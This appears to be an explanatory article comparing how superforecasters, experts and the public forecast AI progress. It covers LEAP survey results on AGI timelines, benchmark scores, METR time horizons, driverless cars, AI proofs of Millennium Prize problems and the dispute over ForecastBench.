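LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, shows how experts and superforecasters have responded to faster progress. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The institute compared the average answers of people who took part both times.

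| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts by almost twice as much as experts, which halved the gap between them. In the XPT, four months of argument had barely changed either group's forecasts. Nine months of news about AI had more effect, but about three-quarters of panelists still stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

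In the same spring survey, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI (2047) than experts did (2050). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it does.

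The median probability was 80% in both groups, so 2050 is not the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at

80% × 50% = 40%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%. The experts' median conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which would put that point around 2057. The forecast also depends on when panelists recognize AGI, which could be after it arrives.

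The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only by coincidence. HLMI includes physical work, and its definition doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. ESPAI's date also comes from answers given in 2023.

### LEAP forecasts and later events

In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, respondents forecast the best score an AI model would achieve by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The experts' median forecast was 31%, the superforecasters' was similar, and the public's was 27%. The best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

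Panelists gave a range as well as a median, and LEAP scores the whole range. Each person states a value q that they think the outcome x has a probability τ of falling below, with τ set at 25%, 50% and 75%. The penalty is

τ × (x − q) if the outcome is above the forecast

(1 − τ) × (q − x) if it is below

Lower penalties are better. Applying this to the typical answers in each group gives:

| Forecast | Experts | Penalty | Public | Penalty |
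|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of a lower score | 23.3% | 4.35 | 20% | 5.18 |
| 50% chance of a lower score | 31% | 4.85 | 27% | 6.85 |
| 75% chance of a lower score | 41.3% | 0.15 | 35% | 4.28 |
| Total | | 9.35 | | 16.30 |

The outcome was above the typical expert's median but just inside the range the expert gave a 50% chance of containing it, so the error was modest. The public's range was too low to include the outcome.

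Experts did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

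The next comparison uses METR's "time horizon" measure. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before an AI model's success rate falls to a given level, such as 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. In spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

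On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had more than doubled and was within 24 minutes of both forecasts, with over seven months still to go. Both forecasts so far look too low, but the official outcome could depend on how many models METR tests. It added no others between May and August, and it had yet to publish a figure for several newer ones, including GPT-5.5. The two forecasts are only six minutes apart, so no outcome can show which group is more accurate.

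The groups differed more about when the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours, with superforecasters giving a median of 2028 and experts 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At one doubling a year, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, and at one every two years, in early 2029. The experts' date therefore requires a marked slowdown. The superforecasters' date looks more likely, although they expected less from AI than the experts did in 2022.

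Superforecasters also look more accurate on driverless cars, but for the opposite reason. In 2025 they expected such cars to provide 2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while experts expected 7%. LEAP's background material estimated the whole market at 13.6 million trips a day, so the half a million weekly rides that Waymo was giving in November 2026 are about 0.5% of it. Unless competitors make up the difference, Waymo would have to grow almost fourfold to reach the superforecasters' figure and more than thirteenfold to reach the experts'.

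As with ESPAI's milestones, the surprises so far make the panel look more pessimistic about AI progress than it was, because overly optimistic forecasts can't be proved wrong until their deadlines pass.

### The Millennium Prize question

In late summer 2025, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The experts' median was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the superforecasters' answers as largely similar, and the two groups' medians for 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%.

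In 2026, AI produced proofs for two of these problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Knowledge of mathematics had not reliably helped people predict this. One expert on the panel supported a low forecast by citing the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to such problems.

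Even so, LEAP can't yet count the question as a "yes". Its rules require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and without one the answer is "no". If AI only assisted, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The institute responded to the Riemann proof on December 4, 2026, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute's position is that a computer check alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

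The prize rules also require at least two years to pass after publication. If LEAP waits for the prize, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI produced the proofs in 2026. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP study, anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He gave a lot of weight to an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

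Mayland took the prospect of an AI proof more seriously than the typical expert or superforecaster, and he also read the rules closely enough to see that a proof might not count in time. Other panelists' answers are harder to interpret. A median of 10% for 2027 is too high for anyone applying the two-year rule strictly, so some panelists were probably forecasting a proof and others a prize. If the answer in 2027 is "no", panelists who thought AI incapable of such a proof will score better than those who correctly expected one but overlooked the rule.

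### Good Judgment's objection

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argued that many of those who gave early dates for AI beating superforecasters on the test also thought that such a win would mean little. The test compares AI systems' answers to new questions with superforecasters' results from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. And because so many AI systems take the test, one could eventually pass by luck.

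Good Judgment sells human forecasts to governments and companies, so it would lose business if clients decided that AI was just as good. Its objection is still partly right, because a win on one test would not show that AI had become the better forecaster. But Good Judgment doesn't dispute the median of 2028, and the institute had written, in the sentence before the one Good Judgment criticized, that people debate the achievement's significance.

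The dispute continued in July, when the institute announced that several AI models had become "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also cited an earlier finding that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had access to, so the model may mostly have been copying them.

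An independent check in August gave some support to the worry about copying but did not show an advantage for the humans. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' answers on ForecastBench's market questions with the prices they had received. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, enough for about 26 to pass a 1-in-20 test by luck alone. After allowing for this, Dominus found that none had beaten the market price. The closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median.

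### Choosing forecasters when a subject changes fast

Superforecasters, chosen for past accuracy, and experts, chosen for subject knowledge, both forecast much better than the public, but neither group is clearly more accurate on AI. Experts were less surprised than superforecasters by the language-model results of 2022 to 2025. Since then, the two groups have given nearly the same forecasts on mathematics, and superforecasters look more accurate on driverless cars and long software tasks.

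Choosing forecasters for their track record or their subject knowledge works less well when the subject changes fast. Superforecasters earned their records mainly on world events, where expecting little change is often wise, but that habit leads to errors when a technology improves suddenly. Subject knowledge can go out of date within weeks, even for very well-informed people. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher who had joined METR and works on measuring AI progress wrote in early 2026 that forecasts made the month before for that year's software abilities already felt "much too conservative".

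In the XPT, taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. An organizer with a limited budget would therefore do better to recruit both experts and superforecasters and ask them again every few months than to look for the best kind of forecaster. Even the median didn't beat a formula that extended current trends, so that formula is a useful check on any panel.

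Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 88%, but the best model reached only 80.9%.

Much of the disagreement about AI's danger would remain even with better forecasts of what AI can do. In a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. But for extreme effects on society, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were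 all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. No group has a record of forecasting events like these, so survey organizers can't yet select participants for their accuracy in predicting them.
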